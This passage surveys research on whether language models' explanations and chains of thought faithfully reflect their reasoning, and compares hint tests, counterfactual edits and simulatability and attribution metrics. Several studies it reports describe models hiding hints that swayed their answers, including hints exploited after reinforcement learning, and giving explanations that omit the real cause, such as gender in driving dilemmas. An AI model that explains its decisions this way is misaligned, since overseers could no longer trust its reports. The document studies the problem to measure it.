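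In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Young, they put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

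Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer and counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Unlike in the insertion tests, model size made little difference. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation between models.

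DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. The standard alone can change the rate substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The rate was 74.4% with keyword patterns alone, 82.6% when a panel of language models also judged the cases the patterns missed, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates from the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

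Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used keywords to compare the chain of thought with the answer text the user sees. In 55.4% of about 10,500 influenced cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The table shows these results alongside the judge's verdicts for five types of hint.

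| Hint | Chain of thought relies openly on it (judge) | Related words only in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 62.7% |

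With the professor hint, related words appeared in the chain of thought in about 97% of cases, but the judge found that the models openly relied on the hint in only 53.9%. The models apparently noted the professor's opinion nearly every time but often gave other reasons for their answers. The counterfactual test would therefore pass an explanation that mentions a cause without identifying it as one.

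The keyword counts probably overstate the gap between the chains of thought and the answers. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, although 93.0% of its chains of thought contained a related word. But the keywords include common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can easily occur by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The prompts also told the models only to select an answer, so a short reply that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily a misleading explanation.

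### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. They ran hint tests on three small Llama and Gemma models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard. But in many settings, replacing these unfaithful chains of thought with three dots changed the model's answer over 20% of the time, so in those cases the text had some influence on the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

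They also sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the hint would turn up eventually. If n of the responses give the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that k randomly chosen ones include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the hint about a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in attached data, or when black squares marked the suggested answer, more samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions of the professor are a matter of incompleteness.

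A high value at k = 16 is easy to reach. If every response had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance would be enough to reach 0.9. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally reads only one explanation, which at that rate would omit the professor 87% of the time. Whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete matters little to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

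### Letting the model choose the edit

A researcher can also ask the model which change to the text would alter its prediction, instead of inserting a word and checking the explanation for it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). Each model labeled a text, edited it as little as possible to get the opposite label, and then labeled the edited text without being told about the edit. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the label.

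In the paper's example, a model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat" and answers "no". The edit counts as faithful even though the original answer was wrong, because the test checks only what the model's answer depends on.

The table gives flip rates with the basic prompt. The e-SNLI task had two labels here, entailment and no entailment.

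| Model | e-SNLI | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 22.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3B | 20.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 8B | 64.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 52.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 55.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 93.7% | 94.0% |

Across all the prompts, each doubling of model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. This can't continue for long, since the largest models are already close to 100%.

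Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the words behind their prediction and then change only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this made the edits overlap more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But the flip rate did not improve consistently, so the edits were not a reliably better guide to the model's behavior. Among the four largest Qwen models, the flip rate on film reviews rose only for the 7B model.

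A high flip rate is also limited evidence that a model can identify the words its own prediction depended on. A model that performs the task well can turn a good review into a bad one without that ability, and any competent classifier will then change its label. Larger models are better at both editing and classifying, so the rise in flip rate with model size may largely reflect those skills.

### Supplying the fact a model calls missing

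Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of the form "I ruled out A because its profile doesn't mention X". If that reason matters, adding X to the profile should sometimes change the choice. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one of six candidate films and said it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film.

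Any added sentence might attract attention to a profile, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length. He then added the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence, separately, to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. In the illustrated case, the model's choice changed only when he added the missing fact to the rejected film's profile.

Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, inserting the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than inserting the irrelevant sentence. In 25 cases only the fact did this, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference is statistically significant, but it is less than five percentage points across about 380 pairs. It was not significant after correction for multiple tests when the same models chose among six candidates, or when three other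 models chose among four.

The fact may also make a candidate more attractive whether or not the model's explanation had cited its absence. With six candidates, adding the fact to the unmentioned candidate's profile changed the choice in 22 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, while the reverse happened in 5, though this result depended heavily on one model. Sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. In the one-third of cases where the two were most similar in naturalness, the effect in the main comparison was weaker and no longer significant.

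Some of the stated reasons were false. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact. The model denied something in its input, which is the opposite of inventing an entity. These errors are easy to detect by reading the profile, but it is harder to tell whether a stated reason influenced the choice.

The clearest effect in the study was unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice in 36 cases only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile, and in 9 cases only when it was in the unmentioned candidate's profile. The candidate that a model names as rejected is often its second choice, so a small change to the input may be enough to change the decision. In the counterfactual test, an inserted word could likewise change the label when two labels are almost equally probable. The explanation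 would then fail for leaving out that word, even though the model never used it as a reason.

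## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

An explanation that describes how a model decides should help a reader predict what the model will do. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. The observer, who can be a person or another model, has to predict the label the original model chose, even if that label is wrong. The simplest test gives the observer the input and the explanation and measures how often the prediction matches the original model's label.

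### When the explanation gives away the label

Suppose the premise is "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed", the hypothesis is that the psychologists ran, and the whole explanation is "we do not know whether the psychologists ran". An observer who knows that "we do not know" signals non-entailment can predict the model's label without reading the premise. The explanation passes the test, but it gives no reason for the label. This is called label leakage, and the classifier in FLamE seems to have relied on similar cues.

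Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E leak the label. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually points to its conclusion. But because of leakage, we can't tell from the observer's accuracy whether the explanation also contained a reason.

Human ratings have a similar weakness. When crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. But the effect was small, and on SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02.

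### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

To correct for leakage, Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model as the observer. During training they sometimes withheld the input or the explanation, so that the observer learned to use each without the other. It then made three predictions for every test example: from the input x and the explanation e together, from x alone, and from e alone. If the prediction from e alone was right, the explanation counted as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is

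LAS_k = mean of [correct(x, e) − correct(x)] within group k

LAS = ½ (LAS_0 + LAS_1)

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy from 90% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 70% to 60%. The overall gain is 8 points, but LAS is ½ (10 − 10) = 0, because both groups have equal weight.

The table gives SNLI results for human explanations and four T5 systems. The systems differ in whether the generator received a label and whether one model or two handled label prediction and explanation.

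| Explanations | Observer's accuracy | LAS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4% | 4.3 | – |
| One model, label given | 99.97% | 4.3 | 19.4 |
| One model, no label given | 93.7% | −15.8 | 19.5 |
| Two models, label given | 99.8% | 6.7 | 20.9 |
| Two models, no label given | 93.9% | 0.6 | 20.0 |

The systems have similar BLEU scores, but their LAS scores span more than 20 points. The single model that explained without a label scored badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. Another system's LAS score of 6.7 has a margin of error of 4.5 points, so it isn't evidence that the system explains better than people do.

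When nearly all explanations leak the label, half of the LAS score depends on the few that don't, and some of those may leak it too. Three of the researchers took the observer's role for a sample of 600 examples. The T5 observer had classified 214 of the explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could predict the label from the explanation alone in 87 of those cases.

### Measuring what the explanation adds to a restatement

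Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare an explanation with a sentence that merely combines the input and the label. For the premise "A dog running in the surf" and the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach", this restatement is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." They trained one evaluator to predict the label y from the restatement b, and another to predict it from b and the explanation e. The score is

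REV = log g(y | e, b) − log g′(y | b)

where g and g′ are the two evaluators' probabilities. If the restatement gives the label a probability of 0.6 and the explanation raises it to 0.9, REV is ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41. A score of zero means that the explanation adds nothing, and a negative score means that it points away from the label.

Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA's commonsense questions but only 0.075 on e-SNLI, where generated explanations scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to templates such as "A implies B", which fit the label but give no reasoning.

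The restatements may also be partly responsible. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that a restatement can leak the label, leaving an explanation almost nothing to add. If the evaluator gives the label a probability of 0.95 from the restatement alone, even a perfect explanation can score at most −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. This is a serious risk in NLI, where words like "implies" and "contradicts" effectively state the label. A low REV score on e-SNLI is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is poor.

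Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is factual, and that it can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong label. Mentioning an invented person could raise the score by making the label seem more likely.

### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues try to measure only the information that remains when the leaking words have no influence. Their method, RORA, has four steps:

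1. Train a very simple classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words that influence it most. Such a small model can't follow an argument, so these words are probably shortcuts.
2. Have a T5 model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, which leaves most of the explanation unchanged.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, always with the original label as the right answer.
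4. Compare its predictions with those of a model that receives only the input.

The loss in the third step discourages the evaluator from using whatever differs between the versions:

loss = Σ_v [L_v + λ (dL_v / dw)²]

Here v runs over the versions, L_v is the ordinary prediction loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor w multiplies the evaluator's output, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. Suppose the evaluator relies on the sentence "The answer is True". In the original version, more confidence would lower the loss. In a version that has "False" instead, less confidence would lower it. At least one of the derivatives is then far from zero, so the evaluator incurs a penalty. The final score is the average of

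log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x)

Jiang and colleagues tested the three measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. The table compares explanations like this with versions that leak the answer. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
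|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human, plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA scores the human explanation almost the same with and without the leak, and scores the two empty explanations much lower. REV ranks the bare answer highest. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks, so the non-leaking group is empty.

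RORA's scores for individual explanations from four language models had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV's. A correlation of 0.36 is still modest, and the tests with added leaks were designed to expose the problem RORA is meant to solve. A penalty above about 100 pushed all scores towards zero, because the evaluator then ignored useful content as well.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on question answering, and it could have more trouble with NLI. In E-HANS, a single word such as "if" can be the real reason for the label. A simple classifier could learn to associate "if" in an explanation with non-entailment, and RORA might then discount the word as a cue to the label even when it is the real reason.

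### A cue without a reason

The three measures treat the explanation "we do not know whether the psychologists ran" differently. LAS puts it in the leaking group. It scores 0 if the observer could already predict the label from the sentence pair, and 1, the maximum, if the pair had misled the observer, perhaps because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. LAS therefore limits the weight of leaking explanations as a group, but can still give the maximum score to one that only signals the label.

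REV compares the explanation with a restatement such as "the psychologists running does not follow from the premise". The explanation adds nothing to that, so its score should be close to zero. But the restatement already reveals the label, so a much better explanation, such as "'if' only states a condition", might not score much higher.

With RORA, the simple classifier should pick out "do not know", and the T5 model might change the explanation to "we know that the psychologists ran". The evaluator would learn to ignore the difference between the two versions. Because the rest of the explanation only repeats the hypothesis, the score should again be close to zero, but this time for a valid reason.

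### Predicting answers to related inputs

Researchers can also ask an observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly different input. Leakage then matters much less, because the answer to the original input doesn't determine the answer to the new one. For example, when "though" replaces "if" in the premise about the psychologists, the explanation "'if' only states a condition" suggests that the answer will change, while the explanation "we do not know" doesn't help the observer predict the new answer.

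Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. The observer receives the original input, the model's answer and the related input, and predicts the model's new answer once with the explanation and once without it. Since the observer knows the original answer both times, an explanation gets no credit for revealing it. If A₁ is the observer's accuracy with explanations and A₀ the accuracy without them,

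NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations achieved 30% of the possible improvement. A negative score means they made the predictions worse.

The related input has to be close to the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with an explanation that compares their weights. An observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends mostly on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

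They avoided this problem by choosing the related inputs from existing tables of records. Six of their seven datasets are such tables. Five contain real data, and the sixth, about employees, is synthetic. The tasks include predicting whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. They turned each record into a short description and paired it with another that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas for a self-driving car. There were 7,000 pairs in total, and 18 models explained their answers. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as observers.

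Overall, explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives NSG values of 11% to 37%. Average NSG ranged from 6.0% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so its explanations made observers less accurate.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The count includes these pairs whether or not the observers were right without the explanation, so some observers may have been wrong anyway.

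In one dilemma, the car can continue into a barrier and kill four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Only the genders had changed, but neither explanation mentioned gender as a reason.

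The models answered each question only once, so chance could have affected this case. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models to measure the effect of this randomness. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual values were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

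The income data don't support one possible reading of the dilemma, that models mainly hide their use of sensitive features. Misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when they stayed the same, but no more common when race, sex or age changed.

### Explanations from other models

A sensible explanation might help an observer predict the model even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top models in each family.

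| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, and the differences are statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers edited her profile to show more years at the company and a higher degree, only GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five observers predicted this correctly from each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

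Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. Explanations from other models achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model they were predicting. A model could produce the remaining gain without observing its own decision. If it has learned that low pay makes people leave, that association can shape both its answer and its explanation.

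### What tables and model observers can show

It is easy to change one or two facts in a table record while keeping the rest fixed, and to score a yes-or-no answer. But each input is a short list of features, so an explanation can be useful just by ranking them. An NLI explanation has to identify how particular words relate two sentences, which this study didn't test. Mayne and colleagues also measured NSG on BBQ, a set of written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to create the related inputs. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the models' results on the main datasets. This may be partly due to the topic, since NSG was also low on the car dilemmas.

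The result also depends on the observer. With Qwen 3 32B as the observer, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. A better observer can work out more from the input and the original answer, which leaves less for the explanation to add.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound firm, which may be one reason other models' explanations worked nearly as well.

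When Hase and colleagues played the observer in an experiment, people were better at predicting labels from human explanations, and models were better at predicting the labels of other models. A high NSG from model observers is therefore evidence that an explanation contains useful information, but a human reader may not be able to extract it.

### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

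In the 75-model study by Siegel and colleagues, larger models within a family were better at mentioning the inserted words that mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its own edits changed its label, and a correlation of 0.78 between size and how closely the edits matched the words people had marked as evidence.

Mayne and colleagues found a clear rise in only one family. The table lists models from smallest to largest, using the companies' product tiers for the last three families because their sizes are not public.

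| Family | Models | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, scored highest. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

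They also cite *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which found the opposite trend. Matton and colleagues changed one concept in a question at a time, such as a job candidate's age, and calculated how far each change shifted the model's distribution of answers and how often its explanations implied that the concept had mattered. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the female candidate 70% of the time, but none of its explanations mentioned gender. The study compared only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose sizes are not public, so its results are weak evidence about size.

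Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared several existing tests and a new one on 11 open models. They could neither detect nor rule out a link with model size.

The measures differ enough to account for some of the disagreement:

| Study | What earns a high score | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | mentioning inserted words that changed the label, and not the others | upward |
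| Kalyvas and colleagues | editing a text so that the model's own label changes | upward |
| Mayne and colleagues | helping an observer predict answers to related inputs | upward among small models, then unclear |
| Matton and colleagues | mentioning concepts in line with their effect on the answer | downward, according to Mayne and colleagues |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | passing tests of whether answers and explanations agree | none established |

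The upward trends with inserted words and edited texts may largely reflect general skill at the task. In the tabular study, larger models were often no more accurate. Gemma 3's accuracy was 39% at 1B, 53% at 4B and 50% at 27B, and its NSG levelled off at about the same point. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher NSG than Haiku and Opus but was about ten points less accurate than either.

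How a model is trained may matter more than its size once it is reasonably capable. Mayne and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. NSG stayed flat or fell during training on general text, then rose during the later training that turned the model into an assistant. The 32-billion-parameter version reached an NSG of 34.3%, about the same as GPT-5.2. Nobody has yet repeated this with another model family.

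## Testing whether explanation and prediction rest on the same computation

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behavior even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, explanations from other models helped almost as much as the model's own. A more direct test is to disturb a model, or trace the influence of each input word, and see whether the label and the explanation are affected in the same way.

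### Adding noise and removing words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the same process produces both outputs in T5 models that write a label followed by an explanation. First, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and increased its variance in steps. If the process is shared, the label and the explanation should break down at about the same noise level. If only one of them breaks down, the two can't be closely linked.

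Changes in the label are easy to count. For the explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues used a quality score:

quality = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input alone)

Both accuracies come from separately trained classifiers that predict the correct label.

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and explained it suitably, though the explanation's wording changed. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, label accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The e-SNLI results led to the same conclusion.

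However, the quality score is a weak measure. Even without noise, the generated explanations lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.86 points on e-SNLI and 6.21 on CoS-E, while human explanations raised it by 7.77 and 21.26. At very high noise levels the score rose again, probably because the classifier ignored the gibberish.

The second test checks whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in each word's vector would affect the label and, separately, the explanation. They then masked the most influential 10%, 20% or 30% of words throughout the dataset, retrained the model, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words.

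Masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both results held on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, although the researchers would have counted a clear effect in just one direction as a pass.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Strong noise destroys the input, so two unrelated processes that read it would both fail. Two processes can also use the same words differently. Given the hypothesis "The student called the judge", a classifier that relies on word overlap bases its label on "student", "called" and "judge". The explanation "The student was one of the two people who called" depends on much the same words, but it gives a reason the classifier didn't use.

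Parcalabescu and Frank add that the tests have loosely defined thresholds for how similar the two responses must be, and that some design choices lack justification.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank also have a more general objection to word-insertion tests and most others. These tests compare a model's outputs for different inputs, but faithfulness concerns the process that produced the outputs. A model could use different parameters for answers and explanations and still produce outputs that agree, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore argue that the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

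This objection weakens the evidence from passing a test more than the evidence from failing one. If faithfulness requires self-consistency, an explanation that fails a sound consistency test can't be fully faithful. And if inserting a word changes the label, the insertion caused that change, whatever happens inside the network. But when an explanation mentions the inserted word, the test can't show that the model mentioned it because it affected the label.

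Parcalabescu and Frank compared the existing tests by running them on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. Some of this spread is unsurprising, since the tests differ in whether they examine explanations written after the answer or reasoning written before it. Still, the pass rate on a single test clearly can't serve as a model's level of faithfulness.

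### How CC-SHAP compares input contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the N input tokens, and the payoff val(S) is the probability of the model's output when it receives only the tokens in the set S. The contribution of token j is

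φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other tokens.

Suppose the input has only two tokens, "if" and "ran", and the answer is "non-entailment". The model gives that answer a probability of 0.5 with neither token, 0.7 with only "if", 0.4 with only "ran" and 0.9 with both. Adding "if" raises the probability by 0.2 when "ran" is absent and by 0.5 when it is present, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. The contribution of "ran" is the average of −0.1 and 0.2, or 0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

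CC-SHAP then has three more steps:

1. Divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute values. In the example this gives 0.875 for "if" and 0.125 for "ran".
2. Calculate the same ratios for every token of the explanation, and average them for each input token.
3. Compare the two lists, a for the answer and e for the explanation, by their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = Σ a_j e_j / (√Σ a_j² · √Σ e_j²)

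If the explanation depends mainly on "ran", with ratios of 0.2 for "if" and 0.8 for "ran", the score is 0.38. If the ratios are reversed, the score is 0.99. The lowest possible score is −1.

An input of 25 tokens has about 34 million subsets, so the method samples only 51 of them, which still takes about four minutes per example.

The table gives average CC-SHAP scores on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer, and the share of explanations that passed the word-insertion test. "Chat" models have had further training to follow instructions.

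| Model | CC-SHAP, base | CC-SHAP, chat | Insertion test, base | Insertion test, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | 40% | 60% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 12% | 32% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 23% | 29% |

Chat models usually scored higher than their base versions, but every score was close to zero. Seven of the 11 models could hardly do the task, choosing the correct label 35% of the time or less when guessing among three labels would give 33%. Low agreement in these models is weak evidence about models that can do NLI.

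CC-SHAP only partly answers the self-consistency objection, and Parcalabescu and Frank concede that it too measures self-consistency. It shows the input's influence in more detail than a pass-or-fail test, and its scores barely changed when they repeated the experiment. But it still works by hiding parts of the input and recording changes in output probabilities, so two separate mechanisms that rely on the same words would get a high score.

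CC-SHAP also doesn't account for the content of the explanation. The explanation "'if' means that the psychologists ran" may depend on the word "if" as strongly as "'if' only states a condition" does, so CC-SHAP could give the two similar scores.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another to find which parts of the network affect an output. Its measure, Causal Faithfulness, compares these effects for the answer and the explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations. This method answers the complaint that tests ignore the model's internals, but Sun points out that such methods rely on assumptions about which internal states are relevant, and that researchers have no observable record of the model's reasoning to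 check those assumptions against.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

One way to check a metric is to create a case where the reason for an answer is known in advance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by changing what a model treats as true, a method it calls Causal Diagnosticity.

For example, one copy of a model learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another learns that London is. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both should answer "No", but for different reasons. For the Berlin copy, the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful, and the same explanation with London is unfaithful. The metric under test scores both explanations on the Berlin copy. It gets 1 if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The metric's diagnosticity is its average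 result over many questions, and random scoring would give 0.5.

The Filler Tokens metric replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Suppose the Berlin copy gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.90 after the London one, and 0.70 after the dots. The Berlin explanation then scores 0.25 and the London one 0.20, so the metric gets a 1.

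The Filler Tokens, Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing metrics come from work by Lanham and colleagues (2023) on chain-of-thought reasoning. Early Answering cuts the explanation short, and Adding Mistakes puts an error into it. For both, a larger fall in the answer's probability counts as more faithful. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, which should leave the answer unchanged. The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. The CC-SHAP row is for explanations written before the answer.

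| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 |

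Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric that beat chance on every task with both models. CC-SHAP was rarely much better than chance. It reached 0.939 with Gemma on a fourth task, analogies about capital cities, but Zaman and Srivastava consider the results for that task unreliable because the edits often failed.

Simulatability scored close to 0.5 because it nearly always produced a tie. An observer can infer the answer "No" from either explanation. A related question would distinguish the explanations, since only the Berlin one suggests that the model would say yes to "Is Berlin the capital of France?"

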